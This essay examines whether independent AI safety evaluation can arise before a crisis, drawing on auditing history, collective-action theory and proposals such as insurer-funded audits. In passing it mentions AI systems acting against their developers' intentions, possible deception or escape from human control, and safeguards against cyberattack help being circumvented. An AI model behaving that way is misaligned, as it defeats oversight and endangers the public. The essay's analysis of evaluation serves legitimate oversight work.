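# Does Independent AI Safety Evaluation Need a Crisis First?

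## What structural independence means, and what counts as a crisis

In independent AI safety evaluation, people outside an AI company check how dangerous its models are and how well it manages the danger. The companies at issue are frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models. Outsiders already test many of these models, but mostly on terms the developers set. In drugs, aviation and several other industries, outside checkers got firmer terms only after people died or a fraud came to light. The dispute is over whether AI also needs a crisis, or whether norms settled early can produce independent evaluators before one occurs.

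### What an evaluation is, and who carries it out

The vocabulary is loose, so this section borrows definitions from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI model or of the organisation running it. Verification is narrower and means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power used in training. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of whether a company's statements are accurate and whether it meets the standards that apply to it.

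Most evaluations of AI models are capability evaluations. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, describes these as tests of how well a model performs particular tasks, and they can be as simple as a multiple-choice quiz. In safety work, the task is usually a harmful one, such as a step in a cyberattack, so a high score is a sign of danger. Evaluators also study propensities, such as a tendency to deceive, and try to break through a model's safeguards as a criminal would. They examine the company that developed the model much less often. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture.

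Developers' own staff do most safety evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, treats internal teams as the main assessors of risk, with outsiders confirming their results, trying other methods or adding capacity where appropriate. Some outsiders test models at the developer's invitation. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models before release, and have found problems that developers then fixed.

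An outsider may do only part of an audit, which *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides into designing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. If the developer designs the test and collects the evidence, the outsider can judge only what the developer thought to look for.

Leaving evaluation entirely to the developer creates a conflict of interest. The developer knows its model best, but it also loses money and ground to its rivals if the results are bad. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early so a launch can go ahead. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, raised the same conflict in the keynote behind Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, saying that companies write their own tests and then grade themselves.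 Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, recount how Google dismissed internal AI researchers and blocked them from publishing critiques of large language models, and how Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. The conflict matters even when nobody suppresses anything, because a team with an ambiguous result and a launch date next week has a reason to interpret the result favorably.

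People use "third party" for very different arrangements, so the label does not establish that an evaluator is independent. A third-party evaluator is an organisation separate from the developer and its customers, and a consultancy whose entire income comes from the developer's fees can meet that description. Raji and colleagues point out that the European Commission's proposal for its Digital Services Act counted auditors as "independent" even though the audited platform would choose and pay them.

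### Six tests of independence

An evaluator is structurally independent when the terms of its arrangement secure its independence, whatever the evaluator's character. Car inspection suggests that these terms matter even when evaluators are honest. Raji and colleagues cite research in which vehicle owners were markedly less likely to return to emissions-testing stations that had not reported favourably on their cars. In such a market, the lenient inspectors would end up with the customers even if every inspector were sincere.

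The terms come down to six questions, each with its own way of going wrong:

1. Who chooses the evaluator? A company that makes the choice can pass over anyone with a reputation for severity.
2. Who pays? An evaluator that lives on the company's fees has reason to worry about next year's.
3. Who controls access? The company can hold back the model version, the documents or the staff that would reveal the problem.
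4. Who decides on publication? A company with a right to veto, edit or delay can keep a bad finding from people who would have used it.
5. Who can end the arrangement? A company that is free to walk away can punish an unwelcome report by never calling again.
6. Must anyone act on the findings? If not, the company can read a damning report, thank the evaluator and release the model anyway.

The evidence is strongest on who chooses and pays the auditor. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, in which auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool than when the audited firm paid them. They find similar problems in credit ratings, supply-chain audits and accounting. They conclude that the audited company should ideally neither select nor directly pay its auditor, as it does under what is usually called the auditee-pays model. None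 of these studies concerned frontier AI, though it is hard to see why the incentive would vanish there.

The evidence on access and publication comes more from individual cases. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. The audit covered only the documentation of a single assessment and did not independently evaluate HireVue's data or models. HireVue handled the publicity and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the report. Even an embedded evaluator, which works inside the developer with continuing access, can still face limits on what it publishes. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR had secured the right to tell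 readers this.

An arrangement can pass some of these tests and fail others, so independence is hard to judge with a simple yes or no. A government institute has public money, so it doesn't need developers' fees. But if developers take part voluntarily, the institute depends on their goodwill to see the next model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this sort of dependence can lead assessors to soften their conclusions. No company picks or pays academics and campaigners, but they have had to fight for access. New York University researchers who studied Facebook's advertising received a cease-and-desist order, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action.

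Evaluators have begun to write down the terms they want. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for access equal to that of a developer's highly privileged employees, payment that does not depend on findings, editorial control, time limits on redaction, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. These conditions still let companies choose their evaluators and do not require anyone to act on the findings. The signatories describe the list as incomplete. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds the condition that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

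Structural independence does not guarantee a good evaluation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a public body, tested facial recognition systems regularly but for years did not measure how error rates differed between demographic groups. It began doing so only after an outside project, Gender Shades, exposed the problem. Strict independence rules are also hard to apply in a young field, where many of the people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding them all would leave too few qualified auditors, so they would bar only lead auditors from holding direct equity and require everyone else to disclose theirs.

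### An honest evaluator on weak terms

Suppose a developer, Alder, is six weeks from releasing a model. It hires Birch, a small non-profit whose staff are honest and expert. Birch gets three weeks with a nearly finished version and writes its report without interference. The contract looks like this:

| Test | Terms between Alder and Birch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Alder picks Birch from its own shortlist | Fails |
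| Payment | Alder pays a fixed fee, whatever Birch finds | Passes in part |
| Access | Alder decides what Birch sees and for how long | Fails |
| Publication | Birch controls the text; Alder may delay it for 90 days | Passes in part |
| Termination | Alder need not hire Birch for the next model | Fails |
| Duty to act | Nobody has to respond to the report | Fails |

Suppose Birch discovers that a patient amateur can get round the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, and tells Alder. Alder's managers think the finding is exaggerated, invoke the 90 days and release the model on schedule. The public learns of the flaw about two months after the model goes on sale, even though Birch has acted properly and Alder has kept to its contract.

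Alder might instead have fixed the flaw, as developers often do when outsiders find one, so Birch's work is worth having even on these terms. But work done on these terms can't assure anyone else, because a customer or legislator can't tell Birch from a pliant evaluator that would have found nothing. Raji and colleagues go further. They argue that when the company selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards, the exercise "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit", in which the company audits itself.

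Removing one source of dependence helps only partly, because others can remain. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* sets out a pooled industry fund as an alternative to direct payment. With such a fund, Birch would no longer need Alder's money, but it would still need Alder's permission to see the model.

### Rules, regulators and evaluators

A safety rule states what a company must or must not do. A regulator is a public body with legal power to enforce such rules. An independent evaluator finds out facts about a product or company on terms the company does not control. A country can have any one of these without the others, but people who make historical arguments about crises often treat them as the same thing.

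The US Food and Drug Administration has real regulatory power, but according to Raji and colleagues, it has largely deferred to manufacturers' own benchmarks when assessing medical devices that use AI. Stein and colleagues found that in the American system for radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, while public bodies only check the auditors. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies, but companies continued to pay the accounting firms that audit them.

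Evaluators can also begin work before rules exist. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR plainly denied that it had meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight.

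In 1937 a medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and afterwards drug makers needed approval before they could sell a new product. This is excellent evidence that a disaster can produce a rule and strengthen a regulator. But the timing of the law does not show whether drug testing became independent.

### Disasters, scandals and near misses

A crisis can be a disaster, a scandal or a near miss. A disaster harms people. In a scandal, someone exposes misconduct, as when investigators found that Enron had overstated its profits. A near miss causes little harm but shows that serious harm was possible. These categories overlap. The Chinese milk scandal of 2008, for example, involved both deliberate adulteration and poisoned infants.

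Any of these can become a catalysing crisis, one that makes a previously blocked reform possible. But if a "crisis" is simply whatever came before a reform, the claim that reform needs a crisis is true by definition. Avoiding this circularity requires classifying the event by what happened in it before asking whether it made a blocked reform possible.

The strength of the claim that independence needs a crisis depends on which events count as crises. If only disasters count, the claim is bold. If a disaster must also involve death or injury, the accounting reforms after Enron are a counterexample to it as a universal rule. If near misses count too, the claim is much easier to defend but much less interesting, because complicated industries have near misses all the time and a determined historian will find one shortly before almost any reform.

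Whether AI has already had its crisis depends on whether near misses count. In September 2026, Cotra was writing after what she called a wave of misalignment incidents, cases in which AI systems acted against their developers' intentions. The evaluators' open letter dates from the same month, and Anthropic announced closer access for METR in October. Someone who counts near misses can see these steps as the usual response to a crisis, while someone who counts only disasters can say that outside evaluation is, for once, starting early.

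### Three separate questions

Whether a crisis is necessary depends on what would have happened without one. A clear case of structural independence being established without a crisis would show that a crisis isn't always necessary, though it might still usually be. A reform that followed a disaster is weak evidence that the disaster was necessary, because the reform might have happened anyway, so we also have to look for earlier attempts that failed.

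Testing whether a crisis is sufficient requires a different search, for disasters and scandals after which checkers gained nothing, or gained a new overseer while the company they inspected still chose and paid them. It also requires looking at what happened some years after the reform. Brundage and colleagues note that conflicts of interest have persisted in financial auditing despite the law passed after Enron.

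History alone cannot settle whether relying on a crisis is acceptable. The answer depends largely on how bad the first disaster would be. The fund proposal in Tech Policy Press is modeled on the German inspection association TÜV, which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded in response to a boiler explosion. A boiler explosion is terrible for the people nearby, but the damage is local, and others can still inspect the remaining boilers. The proposal argues that general-purpose AI could do harm on a far larger scale, so the institutions should exist before the first disaster.

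Whether independent evaluation can be established before a crisis is a separate question from whether it should be. Someone could believe that crises are almost always necessary and find the prospect for AI alarming for that reason. Someone else could believe that early action is possible but still want to wait, because today's tests are too immature to build institutions around.

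## The case that independence comes only after a crisis

The argument starts from who gains and who loses when outsiders check an industry. An evaluator with real powers costs developers money, takes up their time and sometimes embarrasses them, and these burdens fall on only a handful of companies. The benefits go to everyone who might otherwise be harmed, most of whom will never know that an evaluator protected them. So developers organise against strict terms for evaluation, hardly anyone organises for them, and reform stalls. After something goes badly wrong in public, people who had ignored the subject start paying attention, the industry's assurances are no longer believed, and politicians who side with the industry begin to worry about losing their seats. Reform then passes if somebody has a proposal ready.

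The first half of this argument comes from the economist Mancur Olson, and the second mostly from political scientists who study how issues reach a government's agenda.

### Why reform stalls

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that large groups of people with a common interest usually won't act on it unless someone coerces them or offers them a separate reward for joining in. Everyone in the group benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they helped, so each person does better by leaving the work to others.

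Whether a member benefits from acting alone depends on the size of the group. In an encyclopedia entry, *collective action* (2008), Olson considers a group of identical members. A member who acts alone bears the whole cost but gets only a share of the gain, which is a tenth in a group of ten and a millionth in a group of a million. If the group has n members, the total gain is G and acting costs c, a member benefits from acting alone only when G/n is greater than c.

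Suppose a law on independent evaluation would cost five developers $20 million a year each and give 100 million people extra safety worth $3 a year each. The law would cost $100 million a year and provide $300 million in benefits, so it ought to pass. But a campaign to defeat it costs $5 million, and any one of the developers would save money by paying for the campaign alone. A citizen who spends an afternoon writing to a legislator gives up more than $3 worth of time and will almost certainly not change the vote.

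Olson's evidence is largely a count of who organises. Of 1,247 organisations in an index of American lobbying from the late 1940s, 825 represented business. Many trade associations were small. Of 421 in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Olson later observed that no major country has had most of its consumers in an organisation that works mainly for them. These figures are weaker evidence of who wins than of who lobbies, though Olson thought that small industries often won tariffs and tax loopholes at the expense of millions of people.

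Olson did not think business always gets its way. On broad national questions, the business community is a large and badly organised group, and Olson reports that some people regarded the support of the National Association of Manufacturers as a "kiss of death". An industry has its greatest advantage on questions that matter a great deal to it and hardly at all to anyone else. The terms on which an evaluator sees an unreleased AI model are a good example, since few voters have a view on redaction rights. Olson's argument about lobbying doesn't depend on crises, but it suggests that a crisis could turn an industry's private concern into a national question.

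Independent evaluation also faces a problem that many other reforms don't. Without it, outsiders have trouble disproving a company's assurances, and as long as nobody can disprove them, the company can keep arguing that it doesn't need an independent evaluator. *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework*, a post by Forum AI, a group that tests AI models for political bias, compares users of AI models to people buying tinned meat in the United States before 1906, who couldn't tell good meat from bad through a sealed can. A visible disaster gives the public evidence that the company did not choose to release.

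### How a crisis breaks the deadlock

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon examined why governments take up some subjects and ignore others. The book drew on 247 interviews, mostly with people working on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. Kingdon described three largely separate "streams": problems competing for attention; proposals that specialists have been refining, often for years; and politics, including elections and the public mood. Major change becomes possible when the three meet, which Kingdon called a window. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) describe a window as a time when people are paying close attention to a problem, a workable solution exists, and policymakers have both the motive and the opportunity to choose it.

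A crisis acts first on the stream of problems. Statistics and reviews of existing programmes can show that something is wrong, but *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that they are often too weak to get attention. Problems, in Kingdon's phrase, "need a little push". An evaluator's table of safeguard failures may go unnoticed like other statistics, but an AI-assisted attack that shut down a hospital would provide that push.

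The proposal has to exist before the crisis, because attention often moves to another subject before anyone can work out a solution from scratch. Cairney and Zahariadis add that most policy windows close before anyone can use them. If no draft is ready, a crisis may lead only to a few weeks of speeches.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied these pushes as "focusing events", which are sudden, rare and harmful events that draw attention to a problem. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in American politics and found that their effects differed between fields, partly because only some fields had organised groups ready to use the event. Birkland and Schwaeble likewise write in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* that focusing events can reveal harms, mobilise people and open a window for policy change, but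 that their effects vary by time and field.

The mobilising may matter as much as the attention, because it eases Olson's problem. Before a disaster, the people who would benefit from better checks are many strangers, each with a tiny stake. Afterwards, some of them are bereaved families with a much larger stake, and they may well know who the others are. Olson expected small groups like this to organise.

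*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007), a study of the American drug law of 1938, calls it "a commonplace assertion" among scholars that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. It quotes Lawrence Rothenberg's summary, in which a dramatic event stirs up public opinion and the outcry drives elected officials to regulate. Rothenberg presented this as an alternative to capture theory, which holds that regulation tends to serve the industry it covers. Under capture theory, regulation can come without a crisis, since an industry may ask for rules that suit it. But a checker that an industry has requested on its own terms is unlikely to pass many of the six tests of independence.

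The 1938 law is a good example of a reform that was blocked until a crisis. Carpenter and Sin list records of Senate hearings on new food and drug bills in December 1933, early 1934 and March 1935, and of House hearings in the summer of 1935. Congress passed the law only after the elixir sulfanilamide deaths of 1937. Officials who wanted more power were ready to use the opening. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's later history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), credits Carpenter with documenting how the agency's officials worked to exploit such opportunities.

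The case fits the idea of a ready-made proposal less neatly than it first appears. FDA's *Part II*, a page of the agency's own history, lists the main changes the agency wanted in the early 1930s, including quality standards for food, a ban on false claims for medicines, a clearer right to inspect factories and control over advertising. The list does not include a safety review before a drug could go on sale, which became the law's most important power over medicines. The deaths seem to have added this requirement to the bill as well as getting it through Congress.

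### The strong claim and the weak one

"Independence needs a crisis" can mean that there will be no structural independence without a crisis (the strong claim), or that a crisis makes independence much more likely and brings it much sooner (the weak claim). People often give evidence for the weak claim and then conclude that the strong one is true.

A crisis can make reform much more likely without being necessary for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry has a 1% chance of getting an independent checker in an ordinary year and a 20% chance in a crisis year, and that 5 years in every 100 are crisis years. Over a century, an industry would average one reform from crisis years (5 × 0.20) and 0.95 from ordinary years (95 × 0.01). A crisis makes reform twenty times as likely, yet nearly half of all reforms happen without one, and four out of five crises produce no reform. A historian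 who looked only at famous disasters would miss the reforms made in ordinary years and could easily conclude that independence comes only after a crisis.

The theories support the weak claim. Olson explains why a scattered public rarely organises, but he also describes how groups can overcome this. The American Medical Association attracted doctors with its journals and its help in malpractice cases, and gained political power as a by-product. A group that wanted better checks on an industry could in principle grow in the same way without a crisis. Birkland states that his findings hold only under certain conditions, and Kingdon treated a crisis as one of several things that can create an opportunity for policy change.

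Carpenter and Sin's list of what scholars count as a crisis weakens the strong claim further. It includes the gas leak at Bhopal and the birth defects from thalidomide, but also Ralph Nader's report on car safety and *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's 1906 novel about the meat industry. Nader and Sinclair drew attention to harm that was already happening. If their work counts as a crisis, then a reformer can bring one about by investigating, without waiting for a new disaster.

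### Windows that open without a disaster

Critics of the strong claim can object that, in Kingdon's own theory, a policy window can also open because of a new administration, a shift in the public mood or a law that comes up for renewal. Courts can force an issue too. If a judge held a developer liable for releasing a model that no outsider had tested, every other developer would have to reassess its own legal risk. People inside an industry also sometimes change their minds. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) offers policymakers four strategies for getting ideas adopted, depending on the state of the problem, the policy and the politics, which suggests they can do more than wait for a catastrophe.

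This seems right as an argument against a universal law. Someone who still favours the strong claim can argue more narrowly that these other windows are too small for this reform. An election changes who governs, but it does not show that an industry's assurances were false, and the companies still have far more at stake than any individual voter.

The 1938 law gives this reply some support. According to the FDA page, Franklin Roosevelt's election gave the agency "a receptive ear", and a new generation of investigative journalists and consumer groups was pressing for change. Even with this support and a bill, reformers waited five years for the law, which came only in the year after the poisonings.

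Still, this is one law, and five years is not unusually long for Congress to spend on a major bill. Some version, probably a weaker one, might well have passed without the deaths. The election also mattered, because it helped put a bill before Congress by the time the crisis came. If the law needed both, the case shows the importance of elections as much as that of disasters.

A change of mind among insiders could matter more in AI than it did in the drug industry, because so few companies build frontier models. Olson's argument about small groups implies that five companies that can easily combine to block outside checks can also combine to accept them, if they decide that public distrust harms them more than evaluators would. They might not, however, accept terms that they could not later withdraw.

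### The argument applied to AI

Writers who apply this history to AI tend to use it as a warning. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, calls the public scandal of 1937 the catalyst for the modern drug agency and argues for a similar body for AI now. The article states the theory in a heading, "Scandal Converts Science Into Policy". Forum AI says that AI is heading for "our own meatpacking moment" and that the alternative to early action is "waiting for disaster", after which the official response would be "swift, broad, and possibly clumsy". Forum AI has an interest in early action, since independent certification would create demand for the kind of evaluation it does.

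Both arguments use historical examples to support government action before people die, but in most of those examples governments acted afterward. If these examples are a good guide to how industries acquire outside checks, they are also a reason to expect legislators to ignore calls for early action. Both arguments are incomplete without an explanation of which step in that process AI could skip.

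Forum AI suggests that companies might want certification because it would help them stand out from competitors and reduce their legal liability. That would turn some companies from opponents into buyers. But a company that buys a certificate to impress its customers has a strong incentive to choose a lenient certifier, just as car owners avoided strict emissions-testing stations. Certification could therefore produce many checks that are not very independent.

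The two also tell the story of the 1906 food and drug law differently. In Forum AI's version, Sinclair published *The Jungle*, the public was outraged, and Congress acted the same year. Javorsky starts with Harvey Wiley, who became chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture in 1882. Wiley studied contaminated food, won federal money in 1902 to test preservatives on volunteers, and then took the results to journalists, women's clubs and consumer advocates. Both versions fit Kingdon's theory. Wiley spent years preparing the case for a law and building a coalition to support it, and the outrage over Sinclair's book then pushed Congress to act. Forum AI's version leaves out that preparation, so readers who know only that version will overestimate what a scandal can do by itself.

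Brundage and colleagues accept part of the historical case. They write that letting companies evaluate themselves has "a checkered track record in many industries". But they want to adopt the practices of older industries quickly, while AI is still developing. One of their recommendations is an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that Congress created after Enron. A believer in the strong claim could point out that this model exists only because of a scandal. Brundage and colleagues could fairly answer that a country can copy an institution without repeating the events that led to it.

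Some of their other recommendations bear directly on Olson's problem. They want governments to require audits of the AI they buy and to settle how insurance covers AI risks. A health ministry buying an AI system, or an insurer covering a developer's losses, has a large stake in knowing whether the product is safe. Either can refuse to sign until someone has checked, without first having to organise 100 million people.

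## The case that early norms can come first

Insurers and government buyers could demand independent evaluation years before a legislature did. People who want to act early rely heavily on this possibility. They can accept that reform has usually followed disaster and still hold that what developers and evaluators do before a crisis creates habits, skills and expectations. These might produce independent evaluation directly, or at least make it much better once politicians take an interest.

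### Norms as soft law

Brundage and colleagues argue that early norms about access, evaluation and disclosure form "soft law", meaning norms, codes and voluntary commitments that guide conduct without legal penalties. In their view, these early norms therefore help to shape "what more formal, future oversight can realistically demand".

The argument depends mostly on the word "realistically". Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer from earlier, lets Birch's staff read its internal risk assessments for a month before a launch. No secrets leak and the launch goes ahead on time. Birch asks another developer for the same terms, and other evaluators copy the contract. When a legislator later proposes to require such access, Alder's lobbyists can't easily call it impossible. The legislator also has a tested contract, a known price and people who have done the work.

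A few precedents exist. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenAI has published excerpts from its pre-release testing agreements. METR has read an unredacted Anthropic safety document, so it could tell the public whether the company's redactions were reasonable.

Soft law can also entrench bad habits. If three weeks of access and a company veto over publication become normal, developers will later defend them as standard practice. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) calls writing AI audit standards "actively harmful" because the standards multiply, contradict one another and go out of date. It notes that a standard suited to ChatGPT at its release would have been useless by the end of 2023, after OpenAI had changed the underlying model and added images. The paper argues instead for a permanent board that keeps revising the methods.

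This objection applies more strongly to norms about how to test a model than to norms about the terms on which evaluators work. For example, a rule that companies may not veto the publication of an evaluator's findings doesn't need rewriting when models become able to read images.

### Preventing a scandal and preparing for one

Advocates of early norms often claim both that evaluators will catch dangers in time to prevent a scandal and that, if one happens anyway, existing norms will shape the regime that follows. Brundage and colleagues make the two claims in consecutive sentences, the first about forestalling catastrophe and the second about shaping future oversight. Both claims also appear in the fund proposal in Tech Policy Press.

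Preventing the scandal is hard. Evaluators have to find the flaw, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. Testers can show that a model is able to help with a cyberattack by getting it to do so, but if they fail, a more skilled tester might still have succeeded. The developer then has to act on what the evaluators find. Every other developer whose models could do the same harm needs equally good checks, since one careless company can cause the disaster that the rest avoided.

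If evaluators could get firmer terms only after a disaster, then evaluators who prevented every disaster while working on voluntary terms would stay on those terms indefinitely.

The claim about preparation is easier to believe. It fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, in which people who have a draft ready have an advantage. Even someone convinced that a crisis is necessary can accept the claim, and has good reason to start drafting now. But because the claim is compatible with that view, it is no evidence that independence can come without a crisis. To show that it can, advocates need to identify people who have power over developers and would want independent evaluation even when there is no crisis.

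### Insurers, customers and investors

Insurers are the most promising candidates to choose and pay evaluators. An insurer pays when things go wrong, so it wants an accurate report more than a flattering one. If it also hired the evaluator, the developer would lose two of its main sources of influence over the evaluation, which are selection and payment. Brundage and colleagues think this kind of funding deserves particular attention, but they don't recommend any payment model because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

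A form of insurance-linked safety testing already exists for AI products. Fortune (2025) described the launch of AIUC, a start-up that combines standards, audits and liability cover, and compared it to Underwriters Laboratories, the product-testing body that grew out of the insurance industry. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, AIUC runs thousands of simulated attacks on a system before insuring it, and the insurer Beazley backs the policies. AIUC's first public customer was ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices.

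Most insurers have not followed. Insurance Thought Leadership found that technology companies can add AI to a standard policy without any AI-specific assessment. Other insurers have begun to exclude AI altogether. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, urges insurers to demand precautions instead, as they came to do with cyber risk. But it also explains that insurers are nervous because one flaw in a widely used model could affect many decisions and produce many claims at once. Insurers also need audit results to set prices, but developers have little financial reason to buy audits until prices reflect the results.

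Even in a thriving insurance market, insurers whose payouts are capped would have no special reason to pay for tests aimed at the worst disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy pays out at most $500 million and that an audit cuts the yearly chance of a full claim from 2% to 1%. The audit saves the insurer $5 million a year on average, so the insurer should require it if it costs $2 million. But the insurer pays the same $500 million whether an accident does $500 million or $50 billion of damage. Brundage and colleagues similarly expect insurance to help more with the ordinary risks of using AI than with the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

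Large customers have different reasons to ask for an audit. A bank, for example, can't easily test a frontier model itself, and a shared audit is cheaper than having every bank try. If the model later causes harm, the audit also helps the bank show it took reasonable care. Careful developers might welcome the demand, because at present a careless rival can make the same safety claims at lower cost. But a bank cares mainly about harm to itself, and some developers hardly depend on such customers. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence Inc., which has not prioritized selling its models.

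The case that investors will support early evaluation is weaker. A serious accident at one company can damage a whole industry, as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident did, so a fund with shares in several AI companies has some reason to want all of them checked. But the fund also profits from an early release and may be able to sell its shares before any harm appears.

### Governments as buyers and lawmakers

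A government can impose conditions on the AI it buys without regulating the whole industry. A defence ministry could specify how thorough an audit must be, which risks it must cover and what qualifications the auditors need. Officials have a reason to set these conditions, since the public will blame them if the system fails. But they can also back down when the best available model hasn't been audited. Purchasing rules also don't apply to developers that don't sell to governments, or to models that a company uses only internally.

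Legislators could also offer developers some protection from lawsuits in return for accepting audits. This would change the politics Olson described, because developers, the small, well-organised group, would have a reason to lobby for evaluation. The risk is that developers get the protection in return for a superficial audit. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies "something for nothing". They think the case for protection is strongest where a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that even best practice could not have prevented.

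Liability protection could also undermine the insurance route. The fund proposal in Tech Policy Press calls for strong liability laws, because companies that have to pay for harm have more reason to buy insurance and reduce their risks. Broad protection would weaken that incentive, so a legislature that wanted to use both approaches would have to keep the protection narrow.

Auditors may need legal protection. A small non-profit that publishes a damning report could face a lawsuit from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so it might sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest systems, which most need examining. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a "safe harbour" for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. Developers could already offer much of this protection by contract.

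A statute requiring independent evaluation would go furthest, because it could cover all six tests of independence, including the duty to act on findings, and bind developers that refuse to volunteer. Legislators might pass one before a disaster if leading companies already accept evaluators and want their rivals to bear the same burden. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes part of the way. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that signatories comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires signatories to undergo independent outside evaluation if they can find qualified assessors. When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

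The exception for a shortage of assessors points to a practical obstacle. If a law requires more audits than competent people can carry out, companies will buy bad ones. Early norms therefore help even those who are counting entirely on legislation, because voluntary work trains the people a later law will need. The political obstacle is still the one Olson described.

### Pooled money

Developers could also fund assessments together. Under the plan in Tech Policy Press, each leading company would put about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At 2025 spending levels, that would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large listed companies pay their financial auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none became too close to one developer.

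Companies might join because sceptical customers find a report more convincing when the company didn't choose the assessor. Olson's theory of small groups suggests there are few enough companies to reach an agreement. But each would prefer the others to pay, and competitors that pool money may face antitrust problems. A company that dislikes its report could also leave. The plan calls for sanctions against companies that retaliate, but someone would need the authority to enforce them after a company had left.

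### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks competition can spread good practice through what he calls a "Race to the Top" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). When a company adopts a responsible practice, it attracts talented recruits. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies "become much more interested". Customers and journalists sometimes exert similar pressure.

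This mechanism is plausible and needs neither a law nor a disaster. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a company that loses several of them over one issue has a strong reason to respond. However, the evidence is the recollection of an executive whose company benefits from the story. The pressure also works best on terms that recruits can see. Anyone can understand the promise that Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, and a rival can match it in a press release, but recruits are much less likely to compare the redaction clauses.

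Amodei also acknowledges that the race works best when the responsible company is ahead, but that by staying ahead it speeds up the whole field. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic is winning that competition and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. A company can withdraw a voluntary practice when it becomes expensive, and so can a rival that copied it to attract recruits.

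In the same essay, Amodei also proposes legislation that would include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, so he does not rely on the race alone. On this view, one company shows that a practice is workable and the law then requires it of everyone. This is similar to the argument about soft law.

### A simulated evaluation market

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulate an AI industry in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, since the real one can't be rerun to see which of these routes works. The simulation has six developers, an evaluator that publishes test scores, a regulator, a news outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each run lasts 40 rounds, and each round represents about a month. Language models make the strategic decisions for the developers, regulator and funders in some runs, and fixed rules make them in others.

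Each simulated model has a level of ability in each of six areas, including reasoning, knowledge and safety. The researchers measured the gap between a model's published score on a test and how well it satisfied the customers whose needs most resembled that test. A positive gap means the score overstates how well the model satisfied those customers.

The main experiment compared public tests with secret ones. Secrecy ought to help, since developers can't train for questions they haven't seen. In the runs with language models, it shrank the gap on 10 of 13 tests but widened it on the other three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The explanation lies in how the secret versions weight the six abilities. If *c* is the list of a model's abilities and *w* the list of weights, then

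change in score = *c* · (*w*<sub>secret</sub> − *w*<sub>public</sub>).

Suppose a model scores 0.7 for reasoning and 0.5 for knowledge, and the secret version of a medical test moves a tenth of the total weight from knowledge to reasoning. The model's score rises by 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.02, although it is no better at medicine. So an evaluator that controls its own questions can still mislead customers if it measures the wrong mix of skills.

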